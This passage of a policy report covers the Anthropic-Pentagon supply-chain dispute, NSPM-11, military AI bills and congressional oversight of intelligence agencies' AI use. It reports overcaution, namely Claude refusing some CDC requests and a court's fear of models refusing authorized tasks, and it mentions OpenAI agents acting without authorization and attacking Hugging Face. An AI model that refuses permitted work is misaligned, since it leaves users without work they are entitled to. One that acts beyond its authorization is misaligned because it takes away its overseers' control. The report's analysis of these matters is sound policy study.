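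Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the President's constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using its products. The district court also left the department free to choose another supplier. The decision therefore does not entitle a company to sell on its own terms, although it does protect the company from punishment for what it says.

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

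The Washington appeals court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military purchasing during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the department reaffirmed the designation in early June.

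On September 25, the court upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. In an opinion joined by Judge Neomi Rao, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would design a model to refuse tasks officials considered authorized and necessary. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

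The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252, because the law in its own case, the 2018 act, did not require a bad motive by the supplier. The act's wording supports this argument, since it covers manipulation by any person, not only an adversary.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the 2018 act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

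The majority's worry about built-in restrictions is more realistic than Michael's original worry about a remote shutdown. If a company trains a model to refuse certain requests, the model will still refuse them after the department installs it on a classified network. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem, and a similar refusal during a battle could get people killed.

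But the same reasoning could apply to almost any leading model, because developers commonly train models to refuse some requests. It would let the department blacklist a company for a feature the company had disclosed and its competitors' products share. Under Henderson's reading, the designation would apply only to suppliers who conceal what their products do, and the department could still decline to buy an unsuitable model.

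On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open on November 16. In the meantime, both rulings apply. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott, but the department can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. For example, the department could forbid an engineering firm to use Claude to design a radar for the Navy, but the firm could still use it to design a bridge for a city.

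### NSPM-11 and suppliers that restrict use

In June, while the lawsuits were under way, Trump extended the department's approach to the rest of the military and intelligence agencies. Under NSPM-11, agencies must use contract clauses or other means so that suppliers cannot block or disable their systems. The White House also told agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The instruction also covers subcontractors.

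Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads this as an order to drop companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is less direct. It prohibits a company from having the "capability" to prevent use, and a contract clause that the company cannot enforce technically may not give it that capability. A refusal trained into a model fits the wording better, but if such refusals count, most suppliers might be in violation. The memorandum also does not define a pattern of conduct, which gives agency heads wide discretion over which companies to drop.

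The memorandum lets agencies end these contracts either for convenience or for default, meaning the supplier failed to perform. Termination for default is much more serious for the supplier, which may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. A company that had only kept to a restriction in its signed contract would have a good defense against a default termination.

Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as urgent operations, testing and sharing intelligence about threats. They must report each exception in writing to the President's science and national security advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require them to tell Congress and does not specify whether they can renew an exception. Agencies may well need this flexibility. The NSA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos in April, a month after its parent department had declared the company a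 security risk.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth and Trump argue that elected officials, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues more carefully that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting supports this argument. He said Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, which a commander facing incoming missiles would not have time to do.

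The weakness of this argument is that "lawful" may not rule out much. The main limit on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the department alone can rewrite. Members of Congress are elected officials too, and a contract that allows every lawful use gives them no say in what the law leaves open. The Pentagon also said it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, according to a Fox News report carried by WFMD. If so, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted it, and the dispute was mainly about who had the final decision.

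Anthropic argues that a supplier may decline work it considers unsafe. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, but said the company knew how its models fail. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. This position is reasonable for a company that the customer can replace. It would be harder to defend if only one or two companies made models good enough for an important mission, because their executives could then shape military policy without answering to voters. Those executives could also change their minds after a merger or a new contract offer.

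A supplier's limits are also weak protection for the public. They cover only that supplier's models, and the department can do the same work with another company's. The supplier may also never learn that someone has broken its limits.

A third possibility is for Congress to write the limits. A contract for all lawful uses would then exclude whatever Congress had banned, whichever company supplied the model. The department would not depend on a company executive's judgment, and the company would not have to risk its business to keep a restriction. But Congress is slow, and a President might claim that some limits interfere with command of the armed forces. A company might also consider its model too unreliable for a use that Congress allowed.

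Congress has the best claim to decide on surveillance of Americans because that is mostly a question of rights, which no supplier or general should settle alone. But a developer often knows more than lawmakers about when its model will fail. Even with a good statute, a supplier should be able to warn the department about a use and refuse to provide a model for it, though it may lose the contract.

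### What Congress could require as a buyer

Congress could also write conditions into the department's contracts, as two Senate bills would do. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, on June 2. She and Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced a narrower bill, S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29.

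| | S. 5601 | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those with, or seeking, at least $100 million in department AI contracts, if they or their model's developer spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years | Suppliers of frontier models that the Defense Secretary designates |
| Routine reports | Security measures, with each bid and at least every 90 days | None |
| Urgent reports | Within 72 hours for an acute national security risk | Within 72 hours for theft, foreign spying or tampering; seven days for serious flaws or worrying model behavior |
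| Notice to Congress | Within seven days | Within seven days |
| Limits on military use | None | Bans on some nuclear, surveillance and weapons uses |

S. 5601 deals mainly with spies, thieves and dishonest employees. It would require companies to describe how they vet staff, control access and protect model weights, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The notification system in S. 5601 grew out of Gillibrand's earlier bill.

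The reporting clause in S. 4656 could have helped with the OpenAI incidents because it covers unauthorized actions by a supplier's models, including those not sold to the department. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity by its agents on June 27. If that had counted as discovering a serious risk, the company's report would have been due by July 4, a week before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The clause's usefulness would depend heavily on the department's guidance about which behavior to report.

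S. 4656 would also put versions of both of Anthropic's limits into law. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would bar the department from using AI to track Americans inside the country, give them threat scores or put them on watchlists. The department could use AI to pick out an American for investigation only if federal law expressly authorized this and officials had a lawful, documented reason. These restrictions have exceptions for cyber defense, specific threats to military personnel or bases, and people who consent.

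The bill's limits on weapons may be stricter than many supporters of human control want. It would ban autonomous weapons apart from a few categories, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. To field any other kind, the department would need Congress to pass a resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the approval would expire after three years. The bill would limit Senate debate to 10 hours, but the resolution would still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A drone that hunts tanks could become obsolete before it was approved. The surveillance limits and the reporting clause are more practical and do not depend on this approval system, so Congress could pass them separately.

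Purchasing rules apply only to companies that do business with the department, so when the department blacklists a leading developer, it also loses the ability to demand security reports from that developer through a contract.

Congress may also find it harder to learn about disputes like this one. On November 20, Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their dealings with the executive branch, Crowell & Moring reported. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A committee that wanted the emails between Michael and a supplier might have to fight the White House for them, even if the supplier was willing to provide them.

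## How intelligence agencies' use of AI is overseen

If an intelligence agency misuses an AI system, the public may not hear about it for years. People harmed by the misuse may not know the system exists, so they cannot easily sue or complain. A small number of lawmakers, inspectors, judges and government lawyers with security clearances have to check these systems on the public's behalf.

### How secret oversight works

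Congress built most of this oversight system after a Senate investigation led by Frank Church in the mid-1970s exposed assassination plots and spying on Americans. The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The National Security Act requires the President to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. It does not mention AI, so an agency has some room to treat a powerful new model as an ordinary office tool that requires no special notice to the committees.

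Covert action, which means trying to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role, has stricter rules. Secretly arming rebels is one example. The President must approve each operation in a written "finding" and normally report it to both intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may tell only the "Gang of Eight," the party leaders in each chamber and the chair and top minority member of each committee. These briefings often exclude staff, so the eight would have little help in judging a technical system. But most intelligence work with AI, such as translating intercepted calls or searching satellite images, is collection or analysis and needs no finding.

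The committees also control funding, mostly in secret. In April 2026 the Director of National Intelligence disclosed a request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2027. The amounts for individual activities are in a classified schedule, which "has the legal status of public law," according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Under the committee's rules, any senator may read its classified annex.

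This kind of oversight depends on lawmakers being able to argue in private. In May, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, filed two annex amendments about intelligence activities that troubled him. Outsiders cannot tell whether those activities involved AI. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that the amendments had missed the deadline, and the committee upheld his ruling 9 to 8. Wyden wrote that in more than 25 years on the committee, he could not recall it refusing to consider an annex amendment.

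Inspectors general investigate from inside the executive branch and report to Congress as well as to agency heads. The inspector general for the whole intelligence community, Christopher Fox, lacks the law enforcement powers that cabinet-level inspectors have. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), Fox argues that this has hindered oversight, and the House's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would grant those powers.

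Inspectors and committees often depend on employees to report problems. An intelligence employee who wants to take a complaint to the committees must first get security instructions from the agency's leadership. The Senate's bill would let the employee go ahead if those instructions did not arrive within seven days.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges come from the regular federal courts, approves surveillance of particular people inside the United States. It also approves yearly rules for broader collection. It usually hears only from the government. The court can limit how officials collect and search Americans' messages, but it has fewer chances to examine the software that analyzes the results.

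### How oversight changes with the operator

The Defense Department reports military operations mainly to the armed services committees, usually after the fact. It must report certain sensitive operations, including some strikes outside war zones, within 48 hours after they happen. Lawyers call the military and intelligence oversight systems Title 10 and Title 50, after the parts of the federal code that cover the armed forces and intelligence.

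The oversight of an AI program depends on who uses it and for what. Suppose a program combines phone locations and drone video to find a man who builds missiles, and could pick out the wrong man whoever uses it. If the CIA uses it to plan a strike that the United States will not acknowledge, the President must sign a finding and the intelligence committees should normally be told beforehand. If a military command uses it for its own strike, no finding is necessary, and the armed services committees may learn of the strike two days later. If NSA analysts use it only to write reports about the man, the agency has a general duty to inform the intelligence committees, but it might not mention the software.

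Secrecy within the government makes it harder to follow a system from one operator to another. The Senate Intelligence Committee complained that "siloes" between Title 10 (military) and Title 50 (intelligence) space programs impede its oversight, and it now holds a yearly briefing on space with officials from both sides. AI could easily create the same problem at agencies that belong to both the military and the intelligence community, such as the NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery.

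### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House national security lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes secret agencies harder to hold to account. The inner box is the model, whose reasoning even its developers cannot fully explain, and the outer box is the secrecy around the agency that uses it. Together they can prevent an overseer from learning what a system did or why.

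An agency's own lawyers are usually the closest check on its use of AI. A lawyer who doubts an analyst's conclusion about a suspect can ask which sources support it and how the analyst weighed them. A model asked the same question can produce a fluent explanation that does not match how it reached its conclusion. Legislators are further removed and depend on briefings from the agency. A case may never reach a judge, because the suspect does not know there is anything to challenge, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

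The Senate bill would weaken the public check on those lawyers. According to Wyden, it would end Senate confirmation for the general counsels of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the only intelligence agency general counsels who now require it.

In a 2023 article for Lawfare, Deeks suggested a statute modeled on the covert action law, under which the President would have to approve the riskiest uses of AI and Congress would receive notice of them. She also wants lawmakers and government lawyers to understand the technology better. She looks for pressure from people and groups outside the usual system who can see part of what happens, such as technology companies, whistleblowers and allied governments.

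Under the covert action model, it is hard to decide which uses of AI need approval. A covert operation is a distinct event with a beginning and a purpose, whereas an agency may use one AI system for thousands of tasks a day. If "high risk" were defined broadly, agencies would send the President a stream of routine requests. A narrow definition would tempt them to describe their systems as low risk. The covert action model would work best for a short list of uses named by Congress, such as choosing people for lethal strikes.

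A stronger reply to Deeks is that human judgment is a black box too, since people often give tidy reasons for conclusions they reached in other ways. Overseers have always judged analysts by their sources and track record. They could judge a model the same way, with the advantage that investigators can rerun it on the same evidence, change one fact and see whether the answer changes.

This reply is persuasive about the inner box, the opacity of the models, although one faulty model can repeat the same mistake across several agencies, which one faulty analyst cannot. It does little about the outer box, the secrecy around the agencies. An inspector can rerun a model only if the agency has kept that version and the data it used, and gives the inspector access to both. Rules requiring agencies to keep and share these records would therefore help more than a requirement that models be explainable.

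### Current law and the fiscal 2027 bills

The current rules come mainly from the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which became law in December 2025 as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Neither chamber's bill for fiscal 2027 had become law at last report. The Senate committee approved its bill, S. 4615, by 14 votes to 3 on May 20, and the House committee approved its own on July 20. Congress tends to fold the intelligence bill into the NDAA (CyberScoop, *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*), so the AI provisions in the fiscal 2027 bills may depend on the stalled defense negotiations.

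| Subject | Law now | Senate text | House text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | One for each intelligence agency | Gives tasks to a community-wide officer but does not create the post | Creates the community-wide post |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Established functions, including security guidance | Adds a test-bed for researchers and a program for sharing threat information | Would "codify and expand" its role |
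| Money for frontier models | No public figure | Amounts are in the classified schedule | A "significant" increase, with no public figure |
| AI in lethal targeting | No specific review in the fiscal 2026 act's AI sections | A review, a report to Congress and labels on AI output | Not in the committee's public summary |

The fiscal 2026 act deals mostly with how agencies buy and manage AI. Carahsoft's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY26* (2025), a technology vendor's summary, lists requirements that agencies evaluate every AI system for safety and trustworthiness and share custom-built models with each other where feasible. The act bars agencies from telling suppliers to alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint. It also applies the intelligence community's AI policies to public models running on classified systems, but only "to the greatest extent possible," according to the text in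 AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Avril Haines, Biden's Director of National Intelligence, named a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community. But the post is not in statute, and Federal News Network could not establish whether anyone still holds it. According to Carahsoft's summary, this officer shares responsibility for finding AI systems that agencies could reuse, a task due by December 18, 2026. The Senate bill would give the officer more work, including a process for tracking security incidents within 180 days. The House approach is better on this point, because assigning duties to the officer accomplishes little if nobody holds the post.

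The House Intelligence Committee (2026) also promises much more money for "expanded access and use of frontier AI models for intelligence and cyber missions," but gives no figure, so the public cannot compare what the agencies spend on using these models with what they spend on testing them. The committees may also struggle to make this comparison. According to the House bill, a significant part of the intelligence budget does not appear in the documents agencies send to Congress, and only one agency has ever passed a full financial audit.

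### What the Senate bill would let overseers see

The Senate bill, the Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has the more detailed rules on how agencies use AI. Within 60 days of enactment, the Director of National Intelligence would have to review the policies on AI in intelligence that informs lethal strikes. The Director would also have to review the actual work processes within 90 days and report to the intelligence committees within 180. The report would have to list the AI tools, explain how independently they operate and state whether a person must check their output before it is distributed. It would be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary.

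The bill also requires the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, to study how frontier models could cause targeting errors and to identify "the specific point and cause of error." This may be impossible with an opaque model. The council could more realistically find which kinds of evidence cause a model to make mistakes and where in the process a person should check it.

Agencies would have to label any intelligence that AI helped produce for lethal targeting. The label would name the model, describe its task and list someone to contact. This could help an officer decide how much to trust a report, and help investigators after a mistaken strike. But the requirement to keep the label visible would cover only people who use the data "on a system of the intelligence community." The policy would not clearly require the label to stay with a report that moved to a military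 command's own system, where officers might choose the target.

One provision is close to Deeks's proposal. Every 180 days, the Director of National Intelligence would send the intelligence committees a classified report on any "novel" use of AI that an agency was considering for the following year, including its risks and the tests it still needed. The committees could ask questions before deployment but could not veto the use, and the President would not have to approve it.

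The reporting schedule allows an agency to start a new use of AI before any report has to describe it. For example, if one report arrives on April 1, 2027, and the next is due on September 28, neither has to describe in advance a use that the agency thinks of in May and starts in July. A short notice for each urgent case, like the seven-day notices elsewhere in the bill, would close this gap.

The executive branch also partly controls what counts as a novel use. The term covers uses missing from an agency's inventory, uses that break a restriction in the inventory, and uses that executive policy defines as "high-impact." If a President narrowed the definition of "high-impact," Congress would hear about fewer uses.

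The strictest rules would apply to AI agents. The Director would have a year to check whether existing systems for controlling access to secrets can handle agents, including whether officials can trace each action to the cleared person an agent works for. Until that review was complete, departments outside the intelligence community could not use the community's information in their own agents. The Director would then issue guidance, after considering rules for logging an agent's actions and reversing unauthorized ones.

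The same bill would shrink the office that has to do much of this work. It would abolish the intelligence community's chief data officer and Innovation Unit, among other posts and bodies. Some of these may be unnecessary, but the Director would have to finish several new technical reviews within months with fewer people qualified to do them.

### The AI Security Center and guidance against theft

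In November 2025, Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. The bill would expand the role of the NSA's AI Security Center by having it write a "playbook" on protecting advanced AI, including model weights, from theft, sabotage and dishonest insiders. The center would consult developers, national laboratories and other agencies, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill*.

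The bill covers models whose theft could gravely harm national security, such as those that can match human experts in hacking or weapons science, or improve themselves. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* reports that the intelligence committees would get a report 180 days after enactment and another a year later, each with a public version.

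Congress appears to have enacted the core of this proposal a few weeks later, as section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 act. According to Carahsoft, the NSA must issue and update guidance on protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage by foreign states, and identify where those systems are most vulnerable. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* classifies the section as applying mainly to the government, so private laboratories can ignore the guidance. It is still useful to a company that wants to protect its models but does not know how foreign spies operate.

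The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would create a three-year pilot program in which the center shares secret threat information only with American developers that supply the Defense Department or intelligence agencies. The NSA could not exclude a company because of its political views, a notable condition given the government's dispute with Anthropic. The program could not set security standards.

The bill would also have the center offer researchers a secure test-bed, where they could examine companies' unreleased models if the companies agreed. Outside researchers could publish any findings that don't reveal classified or proprietary information. This would make the NSA's role in testing private models somewhat more open.

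### The civil liberties case and the case for speed

High costs used to limit surveillance. Following one person took a team of officers, and nobody could reconstruct where that person had been a year earlier. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, testimony to a House subcommittee for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) argued that AI removes much of this cost. Guariglia's example was a language model that infers a person's tie to a mosque from website visits, social media activity and the location of a phone during services. Each piece of data might seem minor, and the government can buy some of it from data brokers without a warrant.

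Guariglia also warned that officials short of time may approve a model's conclusions without checking them, while company and government secrecy together hide the mistakes. EFF wants Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying personal data it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed the bill 219 to 199 in 2024. The bill fits the problem well because it limits the data an agency can obtain, so judges and lawmakers would not have to understand each new model.

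EFF also criticizes how the NSA has handled software flaws. The agency kept some secret so it could use them for spying, and hostile states and other attackers later used them too. AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, so Guariglia argues that the case for fixing flaws quickly rather than keeping them secret is getting stronger. The Senate bill takes a smaller step and would have the NSA study whether the government's process for deciding which flaws to disclose can cope with flaws in AI systems and the growing number that AI finds.

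The rules on agencies' own use of AI loosened in June, when Trump's NSPM-11 replaced Biden's memorandum and ended a framework that banned certain uses, identified high-impact ones and set minimum safeguards. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects that NSPM-11 includes a promise to respect rights but gives agencies little indication of how to do so. EPIC also criticizes the memorandum's reference to the privacy of "American citizens," because constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. Those protections still apply under any memorandum, but its wording can affect how carefully an agency looks for violations.

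The agencies' supporters argue that delay is dangerous too. The House committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, presented its bill as a response to the "global AI race," and the Senate committee found that foreign adversaries have used American AI to develop hacking campaigns and weapons. Agencies collect far more material than analysts can read, so a warning may sit unread in a database that a model could have searched in minutes. The Senate bill's restriction on AI agents would cause such a delay, because for up to a year a Treasury team tracing money for a weapons program could not let its own agent use intelligence reports.

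AI could make the agencies more open. The records of the Church investigation became eligible for public release in October 2026, subject to a declassification review, and the Senate Intelligence Committee supports the CIA's use of AI to speed up that review.

The case for speed is strongest for tasks like these, where a person can catch a mistake before it hurts anyone. It is weaker when agencies use a model to select an American for investigation or a foreigner for a strike. Many safeguards would also take little time. A system can log its searches automatically, and labeling a report takes seconds. A long approval process would cause delay, so it makes sense to reserve it for the few uses that could deprive someone of life or liberty.

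### The lapse of section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad, with the help of American companies, without a warrant for each target. This collection also picks up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and officials can later search for the Americans' messages. Guariglia fears that AI analysis of this data would greatly increase the threat to privacy.

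Congress has always given section 702 an expiry date so that lawmakers must reconsider it regularly. The law lapsed on June 12, 2026, after repeated deadlocks. Lau and colleagues reported that the agencies were still expected to continue the surveillance through March 2027 under the surveillance court's existing yearly approvals, known as certifications.

The deadline therefore neither forced an agreement nor stopped the collection. The agencies still had an authority that would run out, and privacy advocates did not get the new limits they wanted. The months of continued collection prevented a sudden loss of intelligence, but they also reduced the pressure on Congress to compromise. The deadlock also kept Congress from setting rules for AI searches of the data, which would have fit naturally in a renewal.

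The Senate bill's requirement for reports on novel uses of AI would end on October 1, 2032. Congress would do better to make it permanent, because a deadlock over renewal would remove a safeguard, as it would with the limits on autonomous weapons. Section 702 differs because it gives the agencies a power, which they eventually lose if Congress never renews it.

Congress can also withhold funding until it receives a required report. An amendment to the House bill from Representative Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat, would withhold part of the Director of National Intelligence's funding until Congress receives overdue reports on the 2024 and 2026 elections, according to CyberScoop. The same condition on reports about AI would give the Director's office a reason to send them on time.

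## How Congress divides the subject among its committees

The intelligence committees oversee only part of the government's work on AI, because Congress divides its work by agency and subject. A committee's jurisdiction is the range of subjects on which it may write bills and question officials. The rules of each chamber list these subjects, and neither chamber gives AI to a single committee. When a member introduces a bill, the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, normally decides which committee receives it. This choice matters a great deal because most bills never get out of committee. The House often sends a bill to several committees, while the Senate usually sends it only to the committee that handles its main subject.

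Jurisdiction also affects which agency a bill would empower, because members know the agencies they oversee and can later question them about how they used a new power. If members gave the power to an agency outside their jurisdiction, another committee could claim the bill and change or block it. The main divisions below follow a staff guide that the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, updated in May 2026.

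| Committees | Agencies they oversee | Example of an AI measure |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Services (both chambers) | Defense Department, nuclear weapons work at Energy | The yearly NDAA |
| Intelligence (both chambers) | NSA, CIA, Director of National Intelligence | A legal basis for the NSA's AI Security Center |
| Senate Commerce, House Science | NIST, which houses CAISI | Bills to establish CAISI's predecessor in law |
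| House Energy and Commerce | Commerce and Energy Departments | FRONTIER Act |
| Senate Banking, House Foreign Affairs | Bureau of Industry and Security | ENFORCE Act, on export licenses for dangerous AI systems |
| Homeland Security (both chambers) | Homeland Security Department, including CISA | A Senate bill requiring developers to guard against weapons and cyber risks |

Senator Todd Young sits on both the Intelligence and Commerce Committees. His bill on protecting models from theft gave that work to the NSA. The U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026), an AI standards bill he sponsored with Maria Cantwell and two other senators, went to the Commerce Committee.

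Export controls show how awkward the divisions can be. A bill to settle whether Commerce may restrict a model that customers use over the internet, as it did with Fable 5, would go to the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Neither oversees CAISI, whose tests Commerce would need in order to justify a restriction.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on June 4, 2026. The 269-page draft covered federal research money, cybersecurity, school curriculums, teacher training, workforce programs and safety rules for the largest models. It still had a blank space for the committee's name. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena,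 2026).

Any of those committees could have held up the package, so the authors divided most of it into 11 smaller bills and put the safety rules into a separate one, the FRONTIER Act. In July, the House Science Committee cleared the bills sent to it, while the FRONTIER Act remained with Energy and Commerce. By mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow." He hoped for a hearing on the safety bill in November and thought the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December.

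The science bills had an easier path partly because they mostly gave agencies money and tasks. The safety bill would impose duties on companies, and it became tied to a fight over state laws. The June draft would have barred states from regulating how developers build models, but not how people use them. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it.

In November, Trahan had a new version of the bill she wrote with Obernolte, but he had not agreed to her changes. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

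Splitting the package therefore removed a reason for members who wanted research money to accept safety rules as well. Once the two were separate, those members could vote for the money and leave the rules for later.

Still, the committee system does not explain every delay. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune spent months on a catastrophic-risk bill that fell largely under one committee, Commerce, which Cruz chairs. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who called the bill the only viable AI safety legislation before 2027. It had not become law by early December.

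### Why AI measures ride on the NDAA

A sponsor who cannot get a bill through the committee responsible for it can try to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The leaders of the armed services committees negotiate the final text and customarily consult other committees about provisions in their areas. A provision has the best chance if it gives the Pentagon a task, costs little and draws no objection from another committee's chair.

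The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee fits that description well. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it was included in the compromise defense bill for fiscal 2026, which lawmakers unveiled in December 2025. Trump signed the bill less than two weeks later, so most members of Congress had little time to study its very long text before voting.

Congressional leaders considered adding limits on state AI laws to the same bill, although the Senate had rejected a similar idea 99 to 1 earlier that year (letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Negotiators dropped the proposal after opposition from both parties, according to the New Jersey Globe.

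The defense bill can include measures from other committees if party leaders want them. Controls on chip exports belong to the Banking and Foreign Affairs Committees, but both Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries supported adding some to the fiscal 2027 bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both selling the most advanced chips to China and giving Chinese users remote access to them. Supporters can easily present such a ban as a defense measure.

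Regulating AI companies through the NDAA is harder when the rules go beyond their role as military suppliers, but it is possible. The fiscal 2021 act included the National AI Initiative Act, which required NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risks, though the framework was voluntary and few companies had reason to fight it. Congress has since used three defense bills in a row to give the Pentagon new AI duties, while CAISI still has no statute. This is partly because the armed services committees have a bill that advances every year and the committees responsible for CAISI do not.

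### Proposals for an AI committee

Some members want to combine the committees' work. A chamber creates a select committee for a particular subject, often for a limited time. The committee may have the power to issue subpoenas but not to write bills. A joint committee has members from both chambers, so both must agree to create it. A caucus is an informal group of members with no power to issue subpoenas or write bills.

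The idea has had support in both parties. Obernolte, who had led a bipartisan House task force on AI, told Axios (2025) in February that he was pushing for a House select committee. Johnson declined to reconvene the task force, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*. In December 2025 Jeffries set up a commission of House Democrats to develop policy during 2026, as the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren (2025) announced.

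Congressional interest grew in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could destroy humanity. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that House Democrats were considering a select committee if they won the chamber. Two Democratic senators wrote to party leaders that month. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, describes a panel with leaders from both parties, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reported that Senator Ben Ray Luján wanted a committee that would "complement, not displace" existing ones. His letter did not specify the committee's jurisdiction.

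The debate then became part of the contest to lead Senate Democrats. Boston 25 News' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported that Senator John Hickenlooper was withholding his endorsement while urging both candidates to create a committee. Chris Van Hollen supported the idea but lost to Chuck Schumer on December 1.

| Lawmaker | Position in fall 2026 |
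|---|---|
| Gallego, Luján, Hickenlooper | Want a select committee |
| Van Hollen | Wants a joint committee |
| Schumer, incoming Senate majority leader | Has not taken a public position |
| Wyden, incoming chairman of Senate Finance | Wants to see the details |
| Sanders, likely chairman of Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Has not endorsed it |
| Cruz, outgoing chairman of Senate Commerce | Opposes taking AI away from existing committees |
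| Jeffries, expected House speaker | Had not ruled out a select panel in October |
| Some incoming committee leaders | Reportedly lobbying against a select panel |

*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, supports a joint committee on the grounds that automating AI research is an urgent danger.

Opponents of a new committee have an interest in keeping power, but they can also point out that existing committees already have staff, draft bills and relationships with agencies, while a new one could spend months hiring. The House will have to decide soon, because it will adopt its rules after the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* predicts that the rules package will reflect any agreement on select committees.

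### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress has put one committee in charge of a dangerous new technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons and research under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created a joint committee of nine members from each chamber to oversee it. Unlike most joint committees, this one could send bills to the floor of both chambers. The agency had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed," a phrase Congress later used for the intelligence committees. In 1954 Congress gave the Defense Department the same duty for its atomic work.

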